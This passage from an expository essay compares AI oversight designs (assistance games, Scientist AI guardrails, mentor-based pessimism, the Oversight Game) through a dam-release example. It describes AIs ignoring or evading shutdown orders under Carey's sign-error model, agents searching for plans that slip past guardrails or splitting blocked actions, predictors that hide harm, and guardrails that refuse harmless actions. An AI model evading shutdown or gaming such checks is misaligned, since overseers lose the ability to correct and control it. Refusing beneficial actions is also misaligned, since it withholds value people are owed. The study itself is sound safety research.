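Suppose each design still assigns a 1% probability to the bad possibility. The AI in the assistance game multiplies the possible loss of 40 by 0.01, gets an expected loss of 0.4, and opens the gates without asking an engineer who errs 10% of the time. A guardrail with α = 0.009 refuses, because it uses the silt theory's estimate of 0.60 without weighting it by the theory's probability.

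This difference depends on the worst-case rule. A guardrail that averaged over theories would put the flood risk at 0.016, and its caution would decrease as the doubt decreased, much as the AI's deference does.

Once no doubt remains, the way the guardrail combines theories no longer affects the comparison. If the predictor is correctly certain that there is silt and that the release has a 60% chance of flooding the town, any guardrail with a limit of 0.1 will refuse the release. In the gambling experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail that used the true chance of an explosion remained protective at low limits and generally allowed higher earnings than the one that averaged over theories.

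In an assistance game, an AI defers to people because it is uncertain. Once it has no uncertainty left, it prefers not to ask a person who can make mistakes. A guardrail sets a limit on harm and uses uncertainty only to add a margin of safety, so the limit still applies when the AI is certain.

A fully informed AI that serves the engineer's wishes would not choose a release she would regret, so losing its incentive to ask her may do no harm. But the valley's safety then depends entirely on whether the AI has learned the right wishes. The guardrail's limit applies whatever the AI is trying to achieve, but covers only the harms that somebody has defined. The rankings that Nayebi and Benavoli et al. propose, which put deference or shutdown instructions first, also continue to provide protection as the AI learns.

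Neither design helps when an AI is confident and wrong. If the AI at the dam is 99.99% sure that the farmers will be content, it expects the engineer's veto to save only 0.004. If the predictor gives the silt theory a weight of 0.001, a guardrail with α = 0.009 leaves the theory out and estimates the risk at 0.01. The first AI does not ask the engineer and the guardrail does not refuse, so the gates open even if the farmers will be ruined or the riverbed is full of silt.

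## What caution costs

Releasing water at the dam has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of −40. Opening the gates without asking is therefore worth 5 on average, while asking an engineer with perfect judgement first is worth 9. A guardrail that counted a ruined harvest as harm and had a limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm would refuse the release, and refusing is worth 0. Refusing avoids an expected loss of 4 but also gives up an expected gain of 9.

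Asking even an engineer with poor judgement can be better than refusing. Asking her is worth 9 − 13ε, where ε is her error rate, so it beats refusal until she is wrong about 69% of the time. The result depends heavily on how bad the bad case is, and refusal gives up the least where mistakes are most serious. If the bad case were worth −400, asking would beat refusal only while her error rate was below about 18%, and opening the gates without asking would be worth −31.

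### Adding more doubt than the evidence supports

An AI that is less certain has more reason to ask, so designers might try to make it more deferential by increasing its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this idea using the example of a designer who builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how customers in general value the robot's action, and the robot will also get a rough indication of what this customer wants. The designer can program the robot to treat that indication as less reliable than it is.

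In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait for the customer, but too much lowered the value she received.

At the dam, this loss can arise because the AI asks the engineer when it would do better to act alone. If the true chance of a bad release is 1% and the engineer errs 10% of the time, acting alone is worth 0.63 more than asking. If the designers made the AI believe the chance of a bad release was 10%, it would ask, and the valley would lose an average of 0.63 per release.

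The loss is larger when the AI has to choose what to propose. Suppose one of several release schedules is worth +10 and the rest are worth −5, and the AI has time to send the engineer only one before the rain. Her past remarks point to the right schedule 90% of the time. An AI that weighs them correctly expects 8.5 from acting and 9 from asking a perfect engineer, so its incentive to ask is 0.5. An AI whose designers have taught it to ignore the remarks picks a schedule at random.

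| Schedules to choose from | Value of asking, remarks used | Value of asking, remarks ignored | Incentive to ask, remarks ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The second AI always has a stronger incentive to ask, but with eight schedules it usually proposes a bad one. The engineer refuses it, so the valley is safe but gains almost nothing.

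Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots with one, four and eight actions to choose from, and found that the same incentive to wait led to a greater loss of value when the robot had more actions. They infer that oversight will probably be harder to secure as an AI's decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident AI is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

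### The exploding machine

A guardrail with a low α has a similar problem, since it acts on theories with little support. Bengio and colleagues measured the effect in the gambling experiment of their 2024 paper. The simulated machine has ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns serves as a theory. The agent starts with equal belief in all of them and updates after every pull. It chooses levers at random but favours those with higher expected payouts.

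The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at about 4.1, the average payout of the best lever on a typical machine. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, and a lever whose average payout equals the threshold causes an explosion on half of its pulls. They chose this design to imitate cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every lever.

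The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the chance of an explosion, up to 0.1.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true chance of an explosion | Almost none at low limits, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over the patterns | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true chance |
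| Cautious set, low α | Few, even at higher limits | Low |
| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Cautious set, α close to 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then falling |
| Largest product of weight and harm | Few | Low |

With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a lever. The extra risk initially raised earnings, but at a limit of 0.1 the machine exploded so early and often that earnings began to fall. With middling values of α, the cautious set sometimes led to lower earnings and more explosions than averaging, and sometimes to the reverse. The rule that selects the largest product of weight and harm was about as conservative as the cautious set with a low α. Its proof did not apply here, because the agent's choices affected the data and different patterns could make the same predictions.

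The first pull shows why a low α is so restrictive. For a lever with four features, the chance of an explosion averages about 7% over all 1,024 patterns, but it is about 46% under the patterns in which all four features pay. If the limit is 10%, an averaging guardrail allows the lever, while a guardrail with α low enough to keep every pattern rejects it. If the guardrail rejects all ten levers, the episode ends before the agent can gather evidence that some of them are safe.

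A high α has the opposite fault. When all the patterns have equal weight, α = 0.1 keeps only ten of them, chosen arbitrarily. Each pattern has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if α is below about 0.0001.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the harm bound was at least as high as the true danger, in a test where the agent pulled levers at random, with no rejections or explosions. At larger values of α, the bound was high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Most of its successes came from less dangerous levers, so its overall success rate was a poor guide to how it would handle the most dangerous ones.

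### Why a small limit adds up to a large risk

Even a guardrail that used the true chance of an explosion failed often at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applies to each pull separately. An agent that takes the full permitted risk on all 25 pulls has about a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵).

Many permitted pulls carry less risk than the limit, so 93% is the worst case. But even with a limit of 1% per pull, the chance of an explosion over 25 pulls can reach 22%. To keep the total below 10%, the limit would have to be about 0.42%, and a guardrail that strict rejects many levers that would probably have done no harm. The longer an agent operates, the more it has to give up at each step for the same overall safety.

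### Overcaution without a ceiling

The theorem behind the harm bound limits how often the guardrail underestimates the danger, but not how often it overestimates it. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. A simple theory may fit all the data, however much there is, and still predict harm from harmless actions.

For example, suppose one theory of the river is that the levee holds at every flow up to the largest on record and is 90% likely to give way above it. The measurements so far fit this theory and the theory that the channel is clear equally well. Suppose the levee theory has a weight of 0.02 and the clear-channel theory has the rest. Further readings at ordinary flows won't change these weights, because both theories predict the same readings. A guardrail with α = 0.009 keeps the levee theory in its cautious set and blocks every record release, even if the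 levee is sound. Depth readings could eventually remove the silt theory, but only a record release could test the levee theory.

An averaging guardrail would estimate the risk at about 0.03 and allow the release under a limit of 0.1. Raising α above 0.02 would also allow it, but would discard true theories with equally little support. The existing data can't show which unlikely warning is correct.

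Another approach is to adjust the amount of caution while the system is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that penalises an agent for actions that greatly change how well it could pursue other goals. Designers normally fix the weight of this penalty in advance, but the paper calibrates it during operation and obtains formal guarantees on the rate of violations. These guarantees don't by themselves limit how much useful work the agent gives up. They are also more useful for small, repeated violations than for a flood in the town, which must not happen even once.

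### A mentor who goes first

To limit overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already described such a design. Its agent keeps the most probable theories of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories. Because the agent compares rewards, a large benefit can affect its choice, whereas the guardrails are based only on harm.

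This kind of pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand a decision to the mentor, who may be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

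Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of handing over a decision falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. The proof uses theories much like the one about the levee. For any event simple enough for the agent's theories to represent, one theory matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No observation made before the event can count against this theory relative to the true one. As long as the agent keeps the theory in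 its set, it treats causing the event as worthless. So the kind of theory that makes a guardrail refuse a harmless release also protects this agent from disasters that nobody foresaw.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If β is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is the prior of the true theory, and c is the prior of the disaster theory divided by w, the chance of failure is at most

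(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w and c are both 0.1, limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires β = 0.9995. Cohen and Hutter note that designers could ease this requirement by letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true theory gains weight before the agent takes over.

At the dam, the engineer could act as mentor by making a release slightly above the record. If the town stays dry, the weight of the levee theory falls from 0.02 to about 0.002. A guardrail with α = 0.009 then drops the theory and stops refusing releases of that size. But if the levee theory is true, the engineer's release will probably flood the town. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only what the agent does, so people have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster herself. The design therefore depends on the engineer's judgement to avoid refusing for ever, although it was supposed to be safe without relying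 on it.

Being a mentor is easier in one respect than holding a veto. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor monitoring an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though she would never carry out such a sequence herself. The engineer might miss the flaw in an AI's complicated schedule for releasing water and still run the dam safely in her usual way.

The design has practical limits too. Nobody can compute it for a rich set of theories, and its performance results describe only what happens eventually, so the engineer can't use them to work out how many decisions she will have to make first. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Asking can become rare only under further conditions, such as the mentor's behaviour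 belonging to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic.

### When doing nothing is harmful

In the gambling experiment, an agent that stops pulling levers is perfectly safe, though it earns nothing more, but a dam operator who does nothing before a storm may lose the town. Suppose a flood in the town would cause a loss of 1,000, and releasing water early would cause a loss of 10 in ruined harvest. If the gates stay shut, the storm has a 10% chance of flooding the town, so the expected loss is 100. Releasing water early lowers the chance to 6.9%, so the expected loss is 69 + 10 = 79. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 0.05 would refuse the release, even though refusing raises the expected loss by 21.

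The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of 0, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say involves no loss of generality. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so subtracting the value of shutdown from every outcome doesn't change what the AI or a rational engineer chooses. Here the subtraction changes the value of shutdown from −100 to 0 and the value of the release from −79 to +21.

The subtraction assumes that the engineer compares the release with what the storm would do if the gates stayed shut. If she compares it with an ordinary dry week, she sees an expected loss of 79 and refuses. She also has to know what happens when the AI is switched off. Another operator may take over, or nobody may open the gates when the water reaches the top of the dam. These outcomes have very different values, but the game assigns both a value of zero.

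The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which measures harm relative to abstaining, would allow this release. But it counts any reduction in harm as zero, so a release that cuts the risk to 2% scores the same as one that cuts it to 9%. It also cannot require a release that the agent hasn't proposed.

The paper also measures the whole system's safety by the harm it adds compared with a system that always abstains. A system that never answered would meet this standard perfectly, even while the reservoir overflowed. This standard is reasonable for a predictor that changes nothing by not answering, but an agent needs the conservative default that Bengio and colleagues call for.

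At the dam, the default could be a standing rule that opens the gates gradually once the water reaches a certain height. The guardrail's decision can depend on which default it compares the proposed release with. Suppose the standing rule would leave a 3% chance of a flood in the town. Compared with keeping the gates closed, the release lowers the risk from 10% to 6.9%, so the guardrail allows it. But the release multiplies the odds of a flood by 2.4 compared with the standing rule, so a guardrail that blocks anything that at least doubles the odds would block it. The standing rule then takes effect, which leaves the valley safer than either the release or closed gates would. But somebody has to design the rule before the storm, and how well it protects the valley depends on how well they understand what a storm can do.

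### The engineer's time

Deference takes up the human's time, which the basic off-switch game leaves out. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to read each proposal, 100 proposals a week take 25 hours. Deferring may well be worth that time while it gains up to 4 per release, but perhaps not once the AI has learned more and the gain has dropped to 0.4.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this attention in a model of an AI and a person who can oversee it. At each step, the AI, whose way of doing its task is fixed, either acts on its own or asks. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. The two share a reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The paper proves that, if they can avoid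 unsafe actions completely, some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight. Neither side can then reduce the small penalties further by itself without giving up safety.

Their first test used a 10-by-12 grid. They trained the AI to reach a goal along efficient paths, then put lava on those paths. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and an unsafe action carried a penalty of 50. If oversight removes the danger, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated person could recognise lava but not find a good route, so her corrections were random safe moves. She and the AI still learned to coordinate. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which they asked or oversaw fell from about half to 28%.

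The second test used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one to act as the AI and one as the person. On tasks not used in training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, averaged over ten training runs. If 10 steps in 100 were risky, it would ask about 13 times, compared with 100 for an AI that asked at every step.

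That is a large saving, but the conditions were favourable. The overseer was a language model. A person might get bored after a hundred requests, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work. The scenarios also specified which steps were risky and how severe the harm would be, and both models learned from penalties for simulated violations. An AI at a dam would also have to learn in a simulator, because its mistakes at the real dam could flood the town, and it would learn to ask about silt only if the simulator included it.

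The performance guarantee also may not apply when inaction is dangerous. Overman and Bayati's bound on the loss in the original task requires each correction to be nearly as good as continuing with the AI's own plan. A shutdown may not meet that condition just before a storm.

The engineer in this game also can't intervene when the AI doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible. The time she saves therefore depends on the AI recognising the dangerous decisions. If a dam involved 1,000 risky decisions a year, an AI that asked about 99.4% of them would make the other six without her.

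## When the AI's beliefs are wrong

The AI that handles six risky releases a year without asking has mistaken them for safe ones. Evidence can correct this kind of mistake if the AI assigns the truth at least some probability. If the truth isn't among the AI's hypotheses, evidence can't correct the mistake, and neither deference nor refusal guarantees safety.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies what a programming mistake does to an AI that learns what people want. In the paper's games, a person gives the AI an order and the AI decides whether to follow it. The AI has a formula for the person's reward that contains a number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the person knows.

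The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one game in ten, the AI's copy of the formula has a sign error and gives 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty AI is properly unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, because it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. If she orders the safe action, it attributes the order to human error.

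In 5% of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50 in each of them. This lowers her average by 2.5. The other games can raise it by at most 1.45, so she loses overall whatever orders she gives.

Carey then adds an off switch. After the AI starts the risky action, but before any harm occurs, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty AI carries on because it expects at least 2 from doing so.

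| Version of the game | What the faulty AI does when θ is 1 | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky action | −1.05 at best |
| The AI decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores the order to shut down | −1.05 at best |
| The switch always works | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| The switch always works, but the AI can avoid it | Goes round it | Negative |
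| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 |

The simple strategy is for the human to order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky action and she stops it. This fails once the faulty AI finds a route to the risky action that avoids the switch. It believes she would only ever press the switch by mistake, so even a small chance that she will press it is a reason to take that route. A large reward for shutting down removes this reason, but then the working AIs shut down too and she gets nothing.

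Carey also tries a simple form of indifference, in which the AI gets the same value from shutting down as it expected from carrying on. The outcome then depends on small differences in what the AI gains or loses by avoiding the switch. The human can still stop the AI if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off. But if the AI would gain slightly, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch and the human loses 50.

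The faulty formula implies that the risky action cannot be bad, so the AI expects to gain nothing from letting the person stop it. An AI at the dam that counted the farmers' losses as gains would rate a ruined harvest at +40 and see no reason to send the engineer its plan. None of this contradicts the theorem that asking a rational person never lowers the expected payoff, because the proofs assume that the AI's beliefs about the person's reward are correct given the evidence. Carey replies that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers' other precautions have failed, and a mistake in those beliefs is one such failure.

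Carey chose numbers that make the human lose on average. If only one AI in a hundred had the error, she would gain about 1.25 on average, but the faulty AI would still ignore her. Carey adds that a wrong prior would produce the same behaviour, and that a wrong setting for how much the AI values later rewards could cause related problems.

Nayebi's ranking of goals would work better against this particular mistake. The AI could lose at most 54 under the faulty formula by waiting for the person, so any weight above 27 on deference would still make it wait. But the deference score could also be wrong, and a sign error in it would make the AI avoid the person.

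### Mistakes that pass a test

Designers could verify the AI's model before trusting it. Milli and colleagues proposed a test in which a robot obeys its first few orders and checks whether its own model would also have led it to obey them. Carey describes an AI that passes this test but is still dangerous because it can't tell two actions apart.

Suppose the AI at the dam stores "open the gates slowly" and "open the gates at once" as a single action, "open". The engineer always opens them slowly. The AI correctly predicts "open" every time, so it passes the check. Then it takes over and opens the gates at once. Carey points out that an AI that confused shutting down with another action could pass the check and ignore shutdown orders forever.

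An AI might also lose a distinction it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves to score better on a narrow measure. Such a system could discard the parts of its model that represent consent or harm because they seem redundant for the score. It would then treat people's corrections about consent or harm as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper derives this from a theory of learning and does not report observing it in deployed systems.

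The AI's beliefs about the engineer's judgement are hard to test too. If she refuses five releases in a row, the releases may have been bad, or she may have misjudged good ones. As Clark notes, nobody can infer from behaviour alone both what a person values and how rationally she acts, so the designers have to assume some level of reliability. If they underestimate her, the AI will discount refusals it should have heeded.

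### A guardrail without the true theory

The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues all require the true theory of the world to have a positive prior. Their main theorem requires α to be less than δ times that prior. If the prior is zero, no setting gives a guarantee, because α would have to be below zero and it is always positive.

A weaker result still holds when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The weight then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the true distribution gives an observation and the probability the theory gives it.

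Suppose silt covers only part of the channel below the dam. The depth sensor gives a shallow reading 60% of the time, and the release has a 30% chance of flooding the town. The AI considers only two theories, and both are wrong.

| Theory | Chance of a shallow reading | Chance of a flood | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy silt | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| Clear channel | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.081 |

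The clear-channel theory is slightly closer, so the odds in its favour grow tenfold, on average, with every hundred readings or so. The heavy-silt theory eventually drops out of the cautious set for good, and the harm bound settles at 0.01, thirty times too low.

The guardrail was safer before it had this evidence. While the heavy-silt theory was in the set, the bound was 0.60, above the true value of 0.3. Leaving the true theory out of the set does no harm as long as some theory at least as pessimistic remains. But relative entropy depends only on how well a theory predicts the readings, so a theory can score best on that measure and still be badly wrong about floods.

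If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the AI may never settle on either. Bengio and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin when the AI's only two theories are that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose each theory gives its favoured side an 80% chance. Each head then multiplies the odds of the first theory by four and each tail divides them by four, so a lead of five heads turns even odds into 1,024 to 1. In an endless series of tosses, heads and tails will each take a lead that large infinitely often, so the AI will keep switching from near certainty in one wrong theory to near certainty in the other. A guardrail in this position would alternate between allowing and refusing the same action.

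### Why the theories have to form a list

The proofs also require the set of theories to be countable, meaning that one could number them one, two, three and so on. Prior weights add up to one, so at most nine theories can have a weight above a tenth, at most 99 above a hundredth, and so on, so only a countable number can have any weight.

The depth of the silt could be any number on a continuous scale. If the prior spreads its weight smoothly over that scale, every exact depth has a weight of zero, including the true one. Doob's theorem, which the bound for independent data relies on, allows exceptions whose total prior weight is zero. The true depth could therefore be an exception, although a theory with positive weight could not. Mathematicians have shown that under further conditions the weight still gathers near the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that working out for which truths this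 happens is a delicate problem.

Rounding the silt's depth gives a finite list of theories. If the silt could be up to five metres deep, rounding to the nearest centimetre gives about 500 theories, each with a prior of 0.002 if they are equally likely. For a 95% guarantee, α then has to be below 0.0001. Rounding to the nearest millimetre would bring the list closer to the true depth but push α below 0.00001, and a guardrail that strict has to account for very unlikely theories.

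Bengio and colleagues require that at least one of the causal models Scientist AI considers be correct. They support this by allowing theories of any length, written in any combination of language, mathematics and computer code. Such texts are countable, and every known scientific model can be written as one. The true theory is therefore among the candidates, but a real system also has to find it.

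### What a neural network misses

No computer can go through such a list, so engineers would train a neural network to propose plausible theories and estimate probabilities from them. The 2025 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the search to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. Height represents a theory's plausibility, and the searcher learns the height only of places she visits. She can guess from the terrain where other peaks may be, but she can't be sure she has found them all without going everywhere.

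The network can be slightly wrong about a theory it has found, or it can miss a theory altogether. The paper's safety margin can cover slight errors, but it helps much less with a missing theory. If the network never finds the silt theory, it estimates the risk of a flood at 0.01, and adding a margin of 0.04 gives 0.05, which is still below a limit of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues would also give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least considers those. This helps at the dam if an engineer has already written about silt.

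Missing a theory matters more for the worst-case rule than for averaging. Suppose the silt theory has a weight of 0.01 and predicts a 0.60 chance of a flood, and the network samples theories in proportion to their weight. In 100 samples, it has a 37% chance of never drawing the silt theory. Missing the theory lowers the average risk by less than 0.01, but it lowers the worst-case bound from 0.60 to 0.01. The network would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding the theory, and about 3,000 if the weight were 0.001. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to look for pessimistic theories directly, and they list finding an efficient way to do this as an open problem.

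The agent's own search makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one in 200 dangerous release schedules. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 dangerous schedules has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent only has to propose the most useful plan that passes. The harm bound covers every proposal at once only if the calculations are exact, and a network only approximates them.

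Bengio and colleagues describe the same effect in agents that plan inside a learned model of the world. If the model is overconfident, the search turns up "false treasures", plans that score well in the model but are worthless in reality. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness when they craft inputs that make a network give harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues propose using more computation on suspicious cases to generate explanations and invented examples that correct the estimate before the guardrail decides. The operator could also limit how many proposals the agent may submit, though a capable agent might model the guardrail and search without submitting proposals.

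### Harm that nobody records

Some errors remain no matter how much computing power the designers have. As long as the gauge in the town works, no observation can distinguish the theory that harm means a flood from the theory that harm means a recorded flood. Recording floods more carefully doesn't help, because even a perfect record fits both theories.

A cautious set with a low enough α very probably keeps both theories, but only until the record is first wrong. Suppose the two theories have equal weight, and a branch jams the gauge during a storm, so the record shows no flood although water runs through the streets. This record had a 1% chance under the theory that harm means a flood and that the record shows every flood, and a 99% chance under the theory about records. The first theory's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so a guardrail with α = 0.05 drops it. Bengio and colleagues warn of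 a shift like this. The data come from the record, so when the record is wrong, they favour the theory about the record. After one accident, the guardrail may stop counting floods that the gauge would miss as harm.

The storm's readings would not rule out a theory that gauges sometimes jam, if that theory started with enough weight. The 2026 design partly allows for false data by separating facts from records of what people claimed, but it enters direct measurements as facts. It would therefore enter the jammed gauge's reading as a fact unless one of the data-quality checks that Bengio and colleagues recommend caught the error.

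An AI that learns from the engineer can run into the same difficulty. Suppose that opening the gates a little is her single best move if she cares most about the town, but one of two equally good moves if she cares most about the farmers. She opens them a little. An AI that started with even odds is now two-thirds sure that she cares most about the town, even if it knows that she never makes mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of overlap limits how confident an assistant can become from such a move, and that the limit is below certainty. The AI can get past this limit only if she chooses more informative moves.

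### The 2026 theorem

The predictor discussed so far is honest but mistaken. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proved a theorem about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm. Such a predictor would report low risk wherever an honest estimate would hinder some harmful outcome, and would do so often enough to bring that outcome about.

The paper takes the exact posterior as its standard of honesty, and training scores each predictor by how far it is from that standard. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with never answering, by more than a chosen amount. The theorem sorts predictors into bands with similar training scores and uses two numbers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C is the largest factor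 by which training increases that share in any band. At every stage of training,

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The proof only adds up the bands, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small.

The argument for R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. Its guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users for this to happen. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one false belief about what distresses people could produce thousands of the errors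 together. They accept in the paper's appendix that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the training score.

The argument about C is that training excludes feedback about the effects of a predictor's answers, so no signal steers training towards dangerous predictors. Any increase in their share could then come only from accidental correlations. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

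The paper also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk within the limit. It gives a simpler result that does not depend on C being small. As computation keeps increasing, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and using it with the guardrail becomes as safe as using the exact posterior with the guardrail. This result does not cover the intermediate predictors produced during training.

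LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems as things the argument does not cover by itself. Bengio and colleagues also leave out hostile queries and groups of interacting predictors. They only partly address the possibility that a network holds knowledge it does not report. The network's stated explanations affect its training score, which discourages false ones, but knowledge it never puts into words could escape this check.

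At the dam, one wrong estimate is enough to flood the town, so the argument from coordination does not apply. If 1% of predictors made that error and C were 100, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem also defines danger by the exact posterior, even if the posterior is wrong about the river. If no theory includes the silt, a perfectly honest predictor puts the risk at 0.01, the guardrail allows the release, and the predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem.

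### After the mistake

An AI with a sign error about the farmers makes the bad release and then discounts the engineer's objections, so she loses both the harvest and her means of preventing the next loss. A guardrail whose predictor lacks the silt theory approves a release it should have blocked, and the town floods. But nothing in the predictor works against correction. A survey team can measure the channel, add the missing theory and retrain the predictor, and the guardrail will block the next large release.

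That comparison leaves out what the agent operating the gates wants. An AI in an assistance game wants correction as long as it thinks it might be wrong. It would give up part of its payoff to keep the engineer's line open, and it has a reason to tell her when a gauge looks faulty. A guardrail doesn't change the agent's aims. Bengio and colleagues present guardrails as a way to control AIs that are not fully aligned with human values, so the agent may want the release just as much after the refusal. It might split the release into ten smaller ones, or try to convince the engineer that the limit is too strict.

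*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI that resists correction to an employee who ignores criticism. An employer can usually dismiss such a person, but a crafty employee might keep the job by using legal technicalities or manipulating colleagues. A guardrail that screens such an agent's proposals has to judge every one correctly, because the agent can exploit a single mistake.

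A guardrail, on the other hand, can work even when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Suppose a predictor with the right formula checks the actions of Carey's faulty AI. Before the person gives any order, the predictor assigns a 50% chance to the risky action leaving her worse off by 50, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 blocks the action, however much the AI expects to gain from it. This works because only the AI has the sign error. If the programmers had copied the faulty formula into the predictor too, the guardrail would have let the action through.

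Designers may be able to make an AI accept correction without relying on its beliefs about people's wishes. Clark mentions an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training could reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until cooperation became a stable disposition. An AI with that disposition might obey the engineer even when it calculated that she was wrong.

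Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the AI contains serious errors. The module should be able to override the AI's actions, and the AI should have a small incentive to keep it and none to remove, damage or ignore it. A guardrail can override the AI, but it gives the AI no reason to keep it. Carey thinks a system with all these properties could be described within the assistance-game framework, though he does not provide one.

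## What current AI systems show

Today's leading language models follow neither design. Developers train a network to predict human-written text, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust it toward answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay unsure about what a user wants, and that rewarding single answers discourages it from asking a clarifying question first. LawZero objects that training a model to please people gives it a stake in the effects of its answers, which Scientist AI is meant not to have. Tests of these models are therefore only indirect evidence about deference and refusal as the two designs intend them.

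### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AI to play an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house, and the AI helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

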